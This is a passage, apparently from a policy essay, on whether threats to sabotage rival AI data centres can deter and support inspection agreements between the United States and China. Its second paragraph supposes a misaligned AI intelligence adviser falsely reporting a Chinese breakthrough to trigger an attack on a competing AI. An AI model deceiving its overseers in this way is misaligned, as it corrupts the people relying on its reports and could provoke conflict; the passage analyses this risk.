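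Supporters can reply that the threat of sabotage doesn't have to be perfect to work. A government that thinks it has a fair chance of losing a data centre worth tens of billions of dollars may prefer an agreement with inspections. Inspectors could then reassure a rival that had been considering an attack, and the possibility of an attack would give both sides a reason to let inspectors in.

A misaligned adviser could probably exploit deterrence more easily than any of the other remedies. An AI that analysed intelligence for the American government could falsely report a Chinese breakthrough, and under this doctrine the report would be grounds for attacking the strongest competing AI. Beijing could deny the breakthrough through the incident channel, but the denial would prove little because Beijing would also deny a real one.
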